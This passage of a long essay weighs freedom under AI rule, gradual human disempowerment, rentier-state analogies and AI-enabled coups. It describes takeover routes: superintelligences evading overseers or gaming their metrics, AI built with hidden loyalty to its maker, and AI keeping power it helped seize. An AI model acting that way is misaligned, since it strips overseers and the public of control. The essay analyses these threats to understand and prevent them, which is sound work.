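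Russell's idea of a machine that learns what people want suggests a gentler arrangement. The machine could ask people first, listen to their deliberations and carry out the result, acting as the executive while they remained the legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can obviously serve as a tool. But he thinks citizens are free under a government only if it justifies itself with reasons they accept and they can stop it when they are not convinced. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. A superintelligence that sincerely consulted people would be responsive to their reasons, but if it could also ignore the vote, it could stop consulting them whenever it chose.

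Pettit recognises the same difficulty in human government, since any state strong enough to protect people from one another is probably strong enough to dominate them. His remedy is public control of the state. Sparrow's argument depends on the public being unable to control a superintelligence in this way. He takes this assumption from people who work on friendly AI, so his argument works well against them, but it is much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain controllable.

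A more ambitious proposal is to build the machine so that it cannot want to harm people. Sparrow agrees that freedom would require something like this, because a machine that merely never wants to harm people could still do so if its wishes changed. But he worries that a system with such limits on its desires might not count as an agent, and so might not be truly intelligent, and that engineers might be unable to impose the limits on a superintelligence. He also worries that making its motives permanent would lock in any mistaken idea of human interests it started with.

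The doubt about agency is the weakest. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody denies that they are agents. On Pettit's account, a machine without agency also could not dominate anyone, which would be good for freedom. Pettit does not draw this conclusion himself, but even an agent might lack the power to interfere if it could not form the intention to, much as an agent does when it is unaware that it could interfere.

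Sparrow's other doubts are harder to answer. According to Rost, nobody has demonstrated constraints that a superintelligence could not get around. A permanent limit is also hard to reconcile with self-government. Pettit's drinker chose to give up her key and can have it back at a day's notice. But if one generation permanently fixed a machine's definition of human welfare, people born later would live under terms they had not set and could not change.

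### A good God and a friendly machine

Luck's main reply to Sparrow replaces the machine with God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could prevent it. On Sparrow's reasoning, it doesn't matter whether God ever does. So if Sparrow's premises are true, people should want there to be no God, however good. But many people, including some nonbelievers, want a good God to exist. Luck argues that these people must give up one of those premises.

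He finds that none of Sparrow's reasons applies only to the machine. God's goodness does not give people control over God. They cannot remove God from power, and they would fail the eyeball test.

A consistent follower of Pettit could accept this result and hope that there is no God. In reply to such a person, Luck imagines an alien civilisation advanced enough to interfere with humanity at will, but so wise and kind that it would do so only when that was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. But Sparrow's question is whether to build a superintelligence, and a person could be glad that the kind aliens exist and still not want to create rulers like them.

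Luck finds no relevant difference between God and the machine, and turns to the first premise. He suggests that people should want a good deal of freedom, but perhaps not as much as possible. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence gives humanity marvellous technologies, and humanity grows decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, even though only its machine dominates people.

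Luck calls the resulting ideal optimal freedom. A good ruler would leave people as free as it could while keeping the power to step in when that was right. Because it would count lost freedom as a harm to be weighed against the benefits of stepping in, it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power over their children that nobody fully controls, because removing it would damage the care and intimacy that children need. She still wants parents to dominate their children as little as possible.

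The alien example shows that a ruler should sometimes stop people from doing what they want. Pettit would agree, since a free society's laws routinely do this. It is less clear that the ruler must be beyond anyone's control. The aliens have the most to lose in Luck's story, and they control neither humanity nor the machine. A court in which they had a say could also forbid the attack, if it could enforce its judgment. But the story does show that any check controlled by humanity alone may fail when humanity is the wrongdoer.

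Parenting is a poorer model for permanent rule, because children grow up. Luck acknowledges this difference and does not claim that adults need a superintelligence the way children need parents. If people could never catch up with the machine that ruled them, there would be no natural point for it to hand over power.

Even so, Luck's reply seriously weakens Sparrow's argument. Domination can be bad in itself and still worth accepting to prevent something worse. So even if a friendly superintelligence would take away people's freedom, we have to consider the alternatives before concluding that they should never want one. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI system's pets, though he would see that prospect as a threat.

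### A ruler with owners

Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and the way companies make and sell AI systems gives further grounds for doubt. The God in Luck's argument is good by definition, and nobody owns God or can alter God's character. A company would have to make its machine good, convince everyone else that it had succeeded, and keep the machine good through every later update.

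*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) identifies the people who decide how an AI system is aligned as the main potential coercers, since they can compel users through the system. If a personal assistant blocked its user from buying meat, for example, she would have to live by moral standards she did not share. Whether this amounted to coercion in practice would depend on circumstances such as how easily she could switch assistants. A user who could switch in a minute would have little reason to complain, but nobody could switch away from a single superintelligence that governed everyone.

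An owner who can rewrite the machine's aims, like the robot maker with its remote link, has power over everyone the machine rules, even if the owner never uses that power. Pettit distinguishes an existing agent that can interfere from the mere possibility that such an agent might appear, and this owner can already interfere. If nobody can rewrite the aims, the owner loses this power, but nobody can correct a mistake. Luck's analogy therefore shows that rule by a perfectly good agent might be acceptable, but it gives little reason to accept a machine's rule because its maker says the machine is good.

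Personalized AI advisers, though more modest than a superintelligence, have a similar problem. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Benjamin Lang (2025) responds to a critic, Queloz, who fears that someone could use such advisers to manipulate people where power is unequal. Lang argues that his proposed design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. That may be right, but a user who cannot make the company honour the design still depends on the company's goodwill.

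### Machines without a will

The case for machine government is stronger when the machine has no aims of its own. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) illustrates the problem with officials' discretion using the example of a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The standard is vague, so authorities often defer to the officer's judgement. Even if all citizens had an equal say in making the rule and could contest its use, anyone he stopped would still be subject to his will. A machine that applies a fixed rule has no moods and does not care whether anyone shows it respect. Nobody would have reason to flatter it, so it might do better than the officer on the eyeball test.

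Officials could still use such a machine to impose their own will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that fixed rules would still be some improvement, because people would at least know what to expect. Besides the right to challenge decisions, they propose two conditions to prevent this misuse: the people's representatives must put the system in place, and it must consider only factors that everyone can accept. Appeals could go to a person or to another automated system.

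Sparks and Jayaram also try to explain why many people would hate to have a machine send them to prison, even if the sentence was just. A convicted person can blame and resent a judge, and the judge can feel it. They suggest that this mutual vulnerability may be part of what makes citizens equals. People can criticise a machine, but blaming it makes little sense, and its designers can say they could not have foreseen the decision.

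None of this refutes Sparrow's argument, because Sparks and Jayaram set aside the kind of AI he fears, which is highly advanced and has something like a will. But citizens would need to be able to contest a machine's decisions whether or not it had something like a will, and a superintelligence would make that much harder.

### When overseers cannot judge the machine

Rost considers a superintelligence with a far smaller role than ruling the world. It tries to do a limited task, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. The law lets people override or dissolve it, and its authority ends unless they regularly renew it. Rost argues that even these limits would tend to fail. Theories of government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, which means that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds, and a superintelligence would not meet that assumption.

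He distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, provided they received warnings about its limits. The maker kept the program's workings secret, but it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it. If a superintelligence is valuable because it reasons in ways no human can, people could not follow its reasoning even if all of it were published.

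Even when a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can question its governors, compare inflation with the target and eventually appoint someone else. One check can make up for weakness in another. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, all these checks would weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance for themselves. A formal power to override its decisions would then be nearly useless, because overseers who could not tell a good decision from a bad one would not know when to use it, and the system might be able to get around them if they tried to use it.

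People can dismiss experts without understanding their field, as when a patient leaves a surgeon who has poor results. Rost accepts that a good track record could justify some authority if people can assess it independently, but he warns that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the figures they use to judge it. He considers only a single system, and allows that several systems checking one another might do better.

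A more basic objection is that he has rigged the test by applying democratic standards to something he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and emergency powers. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed. His most useful conclusion is that the less people can judge a system's work for themselves, the less a legal override protects them.

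### The same city with and without a way out

Suppose a faultless AI system runs a city's traffic, courts and budget. Road deaths have fallen from 40 a year to five. The residents can dismiss the system, and doing so is practical because the city still employs engineers, judges and accountants who know the work, auditors check a sample of the system's decisions, and people run everything without it for one week every year.

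The system closes a street to cars, and a baker appeals because she is losing customers. A panel of residents hears her, agrees that the closure saves lives and turns her down. But the panel could have reopened the street, and she can campaign for a council that would. A man convicted of theft receives the same sentence as anyone else who did the same thing, and a human judge will hear him if he objects.

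The budget is different because it may have no faultless answer. The system proposes closing a library to pay for a clinic, but the residents would rather keep the library. The right budget depends partly on what they want, so they tell the system to find the money elsewhere.

Now suppose the residents lose their practical ability to dismiss the system, but its decisions stay the same. The engineers, judges and accountants have retired, the auditors can no longer follow its reasoning, and nobody has practised running the city for years. The council still has a legal right to dismiss the system, but if it did, the traffic lights and the courts would stop the same day. The system closes the same street and gives the thief the same sentence. It even keeps the library open, because it is friendly and people like the library.

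If freedom means non-interference, the residents have lost none of it. On Pettit's view they have lost freedom, because they all now depend on the goodwill of the system, if it has a will, or of any company that can change the system's aims. The baker can still complain, but no one has to act on the complaint.

The residents have also lost their best way of finding out whether the system is faultless. Appeals, audits and the yearly week without it would once have exposed mistakes. Without them, residents might not be able to tell a perfect system from one that had begun to favour its owner. A real city would have to check, because it couldn't simply assume, as a thought experiment can, that its system makes no mistakes.

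If residents keep the right, anger about some other decision might lead them to vote the system out altogether, and 35 more people might die on the roads the next year. Luck's argument is strongest here, because those are a lot of deaths to accept for independence from a ruler that was doing no harm. The city could reduce the risk by letting residents take back control of the budget while the system kept running the traffic lights, or by requiring a second vote a few months later. It could not remove the risk entirely, because a right that people could use only when the system agreed with them would be no check on it.

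Self-government is worth the loss of life while nobody can verify that a superintelligence is good and will stay good. If someone could verify that, Sparrow's and Luck's arguments would be much closer in strength. Residents would then have to decide how many lives they would give up to govern themselves.

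## Could people lose control without any machine seizing it?

The residents of the automated city no longer had a way out, although nobody had taken it from them. Gradual disempowerment is the same process across a whole civilisation.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Aligning each system with its owner's wishes would therefore not be enough to prevent this. Their argument doesn't assume a sudden leap in AI capability or machines that want to rule. They think the loss of control could be permanent and might even end in extinction.

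### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They think a larger reason is that none of these systems could run without people. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

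A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain from supplying it, and because someone values her own work enough to pay for it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. In such an economy, businesses have to make things people want, since consumers buy most of what they produce, and have to pay people, since they need workers.

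States have needed people's taxes, military service and willing obedience. Governments built schools partly because they needed educated workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and they might refuse an order.

Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and plenty of harmful ones succeed. But they have all needed human minds to carry them, so a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. Kulveit and colleagues claim that there was a limit to how badly an institution could treat people and still survive, not that any of this made institutions just.

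### What happens when the need goes away

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sums are worth doing. AI may eventually do both. If it could do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, the workers it displaced could not move up to more demanding jobs.

Competition would then reward whoever replaced people fastest. A company that has managers check every decision will struggle against a rival that lets an AI system decide in seconds. Training an expert takes years, while copying a program takes very little time, and employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages only for people. Governments face similar pressure from rival armies and economies. A manager or minister who dislikes the trend can hold out for a while, but may then lose the market or the war to a rival who replaced people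 with AI.

The mere expectation of automation can have the same effect. If an accounting firm thinks software will do its junior work in five years, it has little reason to train juniors now, and students have little reason to study accounting. The resulting shortage of accountants makes the software necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

Their early example from culture is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and models from unrelated companies can now reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. A harmful ideology that spread this way could outlast its human followers.

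People will probably stay involved in most work for some time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If these teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people are nominally doing it. The study does not treat all deference to AI as a problem, which seems right, since following good advice is often sensible.

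Voters can have the state step in if markets stop serving people, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in either direction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing workers would have similar reasons to do the same. State support could also make people politically dependent. If they live on government payments and the government gets its money from AI companies, they need the government more than ever but it needs them less.

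Each of these steps is plausible, but the conclusion depends on how much human work AI replaces. If a state still needed a fifth of its citizens to run the power stations and hospitals, that fifth could bargain with it, perhaps on behalf of the rest. People would lose control completely only if AI became a better and cheaper substitute for them almost everywhere, including in the jobs where a strike does the most damage.

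People could lose much of their influence over the economy and the state before AI can run an entire economy, and that would leave them less able to resist an AI takeover. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the same theme, objected on the forum LessWrong that AI able to run an entire economy would already be dangerously capable, so a takeover should worry people more than lost jobs. That may be true of full automation, but the loss of influence could begin earlier.

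### Richer, with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities or to keep basic freedoms, even though the society around them is rich.

A hypothetical economy shows how the first can turn into the second. It produces 100 units of output a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital. AI then raises output to 1,000, of which workers earn 100. Suppose the prices of ordinary goods stay the same, the amount of land is fixed, and both groups spend a tenth of their income on land.

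| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 900 |
| Wages as a share of output | 60% | 10% |
| Workers' spending on land | 6 | 10 |
| Owners' spending on land | 4 | 90 |
| Land that workers can afford | 60% | 10% |

Workers can buy two-thirds more clothes, films and medicine than before, so by the usual measures they are better off. But owners' income has risen more than twentyfold, so owners can outbid them for anything scarce, and workers end up with a sixth of the land they used to have. If workers needed a fifth of the land to grow their food, they would have to give up much else to get it. Kulveit and colleagues expect absolute disempowerment to happen partly this way, as AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. They compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed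 and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

The example leaves open who receives the 900. If the workers owned the capital in equal parts, the fall in the wage share would cost them nothing. If a few rich families owned it, workers would have lost influence to other people, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. For humanity to lose influence, the owners must also stop making the decisions, perhaps because they let AI systems manage their investments and can't understand the systems' choices. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push owners towards this too, but a falling wage share is not evidence that owners are giving up control.

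People can sometimes regain lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The second condition is more useful to watch, because a country that had handed most decisions to AI but could still take them back would be in a far better position than one that had handed over fewer and could not.

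### Reading the labour market

Jobs and wages can easily mislead as early signs that people are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over tasks until none is left for people. Wages rise at first, because machines that do only some of the work make the people doing the rest more productive. Wages then collapse before automation is complete, because too many workers compete for too few remaining tasks.

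Rising wages in the early years therefore can't show whether the argument is right, because both its supporters and people who think AI will raise wages indefinitely expect wages to rise at first. High adoption of AI can't show this either, because a law firm that drafts contracts with AI may dismiss its junior lawyers, or it may charge less, attract more clients and hire more people.

Young workers are a better test. If firms stop training people for work they expect to automate, beginners should have trouble finding jobs first, while experienced staff keep theirs and total employment holds up. But firms also cut junior hiring in recessions and after they have hired too many people. A convincing study would have to compare young and older workers in the same occupations, and compare occupations that AI can do with ones it can't. Even a clear fall in junior jobs would support only the first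 part of the argument, that employers need some people less, and not the claim that governments have started to ignore them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring influence more directly. They would track labour's and AI's shares of output separately, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation and whether elections still change what governments do. A lasting fall in labour's share from around 60% would be stronger evidence that people are losing influence than one bad year for graduate jobs.

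### States that live on oil

Rentier states already need their citizens less than most governments do, because they get much of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people's work. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that advanced AI could put every government in that position, and large companies too.

The Intelligence Curse gives two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by taxes gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make its citizens more productive, while one funded by oil needs only enough of these to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to look after people even more than oil does. Oil runs out and people have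 to pump it, while AI could keep improving and could also replace the people in the army and the civil service.

They suggest that government accounts would give an early warning. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the rich countries of the OECD. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their biggest customers grew to a share like oil's in those countries, the curse would be taking hold.

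Oil states do not all treat their people alike. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. So *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, overstates the case when it claims that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

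Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which persuaded some rulers to build a welfare state. That supports Drago and Laine's second reason, since Omanis got hospitals when their ruler had something to fear from them. The Omani case also shows that people can receive a great deal without gaining control. In Pettit's terms, the Omani state was a generous master. Drago and Laine doubt that even this generosity would continue once governments have AI, because automated surveillance and cheap armed drones would give them much less reason to fear a revolt.

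### The evidence on oil and democracy

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last. No country with a high income from oil and gas has successfully become democratic since 1960. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combines 246 estimates from 29 studies and finds a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though the link varies a good deal by region and by national institutions.

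The best-known challenge came from Haber and Menaldo in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Other differences between countries could explain both why some depend on oil and why they lack democracy. So Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that dependence on oil made countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran that analysis and found that between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as those with oil income above $500 a person. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated contracts and began to collect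 the profit, most of which a handful of foreign companies had previously kept.

For AI, this suggests that the harm depends on who gets the money. If AI companies kept their profits and paid little tax, governments would still need taxpayers, at least while people had incomes to tax. The companies would gain the independence that oil money gives a government. If governments taxed AI heavily or nationalised it, they would be more like the oil states after 1980.

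Ross also describes a field experiment in Indonesia on how the money changes citizens' behaviour. One group of citizens received a "taxation" treatment and another a "windfall" treatment, and only the "taxation" group monitored public officials more closely. One experiment in one district is limited evidence, but the result is what the theory predicts.

The evidence is much weaker for countries that are already democratic. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it can help bring down democracies in poorer countries. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the matter. Masi and Ricciuti find in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that oil's effect on democracy differs between countries, and Drago and Laine cite their finding that countries which were already quite democratic escaped the harm. Swenson and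 Schmoll report in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics as the curse theory predicts. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson say that researchers still disagree about whether a political curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule.

Norway is the best counter-example. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and an attentive press. It put the proceeds into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway is among the richest and happiest countries in the world. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised its finance ministry, doubts that countries without that kind of government and press could easily copy it.

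Many of the countries building advanced AI look more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea, which weakens the comparison with oil states. Norway shows that a good democracy can survive a large windfall. But its state still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to work, pay tax and serve in the army. No country has yet shown whether a democracy can survive when the state needs hardly any of its people.

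### Would people let it happen?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so they can use politics to counter any threat of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until elections changed very little. That could happen, but voters would have many chances to object before it did.

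The fullest criticism along these lines is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that gradual scenarios describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and that they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds them back. Yet people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight, which has changed the course of earlier technologies.

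His older examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. His recent ones include the 2023 screenwriters' strike over AI and other matters, hunger strikes against AI development, and attempts to sabotage models by feeding them bad data. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than mill hands were. A politics of AI could then form, dividing people who depend on the AI industry from people it has displaced.

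Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers and regulates markets, China's government tightly controls both AI and public debate, and the United States has mostly left companies alone. A single worldwide slide into losing control therefore seems unlikely to him. Even within a country, some people may resist a machine they feel is limiting their freedom, while others grow attached to it and defend it.

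His most original idea is the "social singularity", a sharp break in society that happens before very powerful AI arrives, because people expect it. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, a prediction that people will lose control could lead them to restrict AI in time to keep control.

This is a serious gap in the original argument, though Kulveit and colleagues had addressed part of it in 2025. They gave reasons to doubt that people would notice and coordinate: companies would use their growing wealth to oppose restrictions, and countries that held back might fall behind those that didn't. If so, the divergence that reassures Jedlička could make matters worse, because the countries that protected their people best might become the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to let governments break up unrest early, an argument Jedlička thinks they rely on too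 much.

The historical examples do not clearly support Jedlička. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Strikes have achieved more, but they work because employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that need. His criticism is therefore most convincing about the next few years, while companies and governments still depend on people and organised workers could win rules that last, and less convincing about a later period in which workers had lost that leverage. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before people revolted, and that a government might then crush the revolt.

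### Income that others can withdraw

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They think most limits on AI's influence would only delay it, because the more companies and countries lose by obeying a limit, the more reason they have to evade it. A delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to secure a more durable solution.

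People would need to secure bargaining power, the ability to get good terms because the other side would lose something without a deal. Income can help, but a monthly payment gives its recipients little bargaining power if the payer could stop it tomorrow and lose nothing.

**Owning the machines.** If people owned shares in the companies that profit from AI, they would not need wages to keep their share of the economy's income. In the invented economy above, workers would need 600 of the 1,000 units to regain a 60% share. Wages supply 100, so they would have to own about 56% of the capital to earn the other 500. Shares with votes would also give them a say in what the companies did, which a payment alone would not. They would lose much of that say if their shares carried no votes, or if families short of money sold theirs to richer ones.

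Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital isn't enough to keep power in a period of rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs with newer kinds of wealth. Small shareholders in today's AI companies could likewise lose out to whoever owned the next technology. Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it. A government that needed nothing from shareholders could confiscate their shares as easily as it could cut a benefit, although it would make more enemies if most voters owned shares.

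A government could own the shares on everyone's behalf through a public wealth fund. Norway's fund belongs to the state, which decides how to use it. Alaska set up a fund for part of its oil income in 1976, and since 1982 it has sent almost every resident a yearly payment. The payment gives the public a direct interest in the fund and makes cuts unpopular, but it has not prevented them. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the payment, so each recipient got roughly $1,000 instead of $2,000. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the veto was legal.

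Alaskans could still campaign against him and elect someone else, so they were not at his mercy as a slave is at a master's. The fund gave them income and a reason to vote, but their power came from their votes. A country could make the payment harder to withdraw by writing it into the constitution, but this would work only as long as the government obeyed the courts.

**Taxes and a basic income.** *Position* recommends a "token tax" on AI use, charged per token, the small unit of text in which companies usually meter it. The paper urges governments to pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. This timing is sensible because a government is more likely to make a generous promise to people it still needs. But the tax would also speed up the problem it is meant to solve, because the more revenue a state collects from AI, the less it depends on its citizens.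 Drago and Laine add that countries competing for AI companies may hesitate to tax them enough to pay for a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

A basic income would give people some power over employers. A worker who can pay her rent without a job can refuse a bad one, so in Pettit's terms her boss dominates her less. But she would depend more on the government, which could lower the payment or attach conditions to it. Whether she was freer overall would depend on how well she and other voters controlled the government.

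People might keep more control if the government gave each person a share of the AI income first and then taxed it back to pay for public services. The government could end up with the same amount, but citizens would see it taking money that was theirs, and the Indonesian experiment suggests that this makes people watch officials more closely. Nobody has tried this with AI income, and a government that collected the money could still decide not to hand it over.

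**Work reserved for people.** Many parents would prefer a human teacher even if a machine taught just as well, but Drago and Laine argue that this preference doesn't protect the job unless someone is willing and able to pay for it. If the state no longer gains from educated workers, and parents no longer earn enough to pay school fees, the job disappears even though no machine can do it properly. A law could require schools to employ people, but the jobs would then depend on the law. Teachers who went on strike would inconvenience families without costing the government much.

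Reserving work for people gives them more power when their refusal would stop something important. Examples are a judge who must sign a sentence, an engineer who must approve a change to the power grid, and a legislator whose vote a budget needs. Kulveit and colleagues favour requiring people to make critical decisions, though they expect companies to look for ways round such rules. For their approval to be more than a formality, the people in those posts would need to understand what they were approving, have time to think about it, and be able to say no without losing their jobs.

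These posts need not employ many people, so they would do little to replace lost wages. But they would mean a government still needed the consent of people it did not fully control. This matters most for soldiers and senior officials, because a ruler who wants to use force against the public has always needed enough of them to obey.

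## Could a few people use AI and robots to dominate everyone else?

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone. A leader who turns on the public needs soldiers to control the streets, police to make arrests and officials to move money, and any of them can refuse. Laws help them recognise orders they should refuse, but refusal can limit a leader even where the law is weak, because orders have no effect unless people carry them out.

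A coup in Germany failed this way in March 1920. Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, and General Walther von Lüttwitz sent several thousand troops into Berlin, and the elected government fled. Its supporters called a general strike, which millions of workers joined, and Berlin lost its trams, gas and electricity. Senior civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. Kapp held the government buildings but could not govern, and he gave up after four days.

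Refusal had also helped Kapp at the start. When the defence minister asked the army's commanders to protect the government, most were unwilling to fire on fellow soldiers. People who are free to refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one, and so could AI and robots if they had the same freedom.

### What obedient machines would change

A modern leader would face much the same obstacle as Kapp. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected head of state who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of the armed forces, the police and the bureaucracy, whose members might refuse. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their bosses and indifferent to the law, and argues that replacing people with them would seriously weaken this safeguard.

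Part of the reason is the number of people who must agree. Suppose a plot needs 20 unit commanders to obey, and each is 90% likely to do so. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 12% of the time. If copies of one AI system command all 20 units, they may in effect make a single decision, so if that system is also 90% likely to obey, all 20 units would obey about 90% of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so a human plot would probably do better than 12%, but it would still have to persuade many people. Using one AI system could also block a plot, since a system that reliably refused would refuse in all 20 units at once.

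In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, even in an established democracy. AXRP's podcast interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starts with how people stage coups without AI. Such coups have always needed other people's help, and each of the paper's three main routes is a way to seize power without it.

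The first route is for a leader, such as a president or a general, to replace staff with AI systems and robots that are openly loyal to him personally. Each replacement might be legal and even save money, so there may be no obvious moment to object. By the time he gives an unlawful order, he will have replaced the people who would have refused it.

Someone in charge of an AI project could gain power less visibly by secretly having its systems built to serve him while they appear to serve their customers. If a government or an army adopted systems with this hidden loyalty, he would have power inside it without holding office. AI systems that help to build their successors might also pass the loyalty on. The household robot's maker had this kind of power through its unused remote link. Disconnecting the link would remove that power, but it wouldn't remove a hidden loyalty, which would be part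 of the system's own aims.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. They may not need robots at first. A small group with the equivalent of thousands of expert advisers could gain influence by ordinary means until nobody could stop it.

### Rivals, robots and the plotter's own risk

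Several companies build advanced AI, so a group that tried to seize power with one company's models would face opponents using another's. This objection applies most strongly to the concern about exclusive access to advanced AI, which would help the group only if its models were well ahead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a lead could widen quickly once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons, which would end the rivalry.

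Competition between developers protects much less against the first route. A president who already commands the army needs only a model good enough to run the army, and a rival company's better model is of little use to his opponents if it controls no weapons. Armies could reduce this risk by buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, as the paper recommends, as long as no single person can command all of those systems.

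The plotter would also be taking a risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would expose everyone else to an AI takeover as well as to his own rule.

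The limits of robots may be the most immediate obstacle to a few people dominating everyone else. Software can draft decrees and freeze bank accounts, but controlling a city takes physical work. If robots could not yet do that work, a would-be dictator would still need many people to do it.

### Weapons that choose their targets

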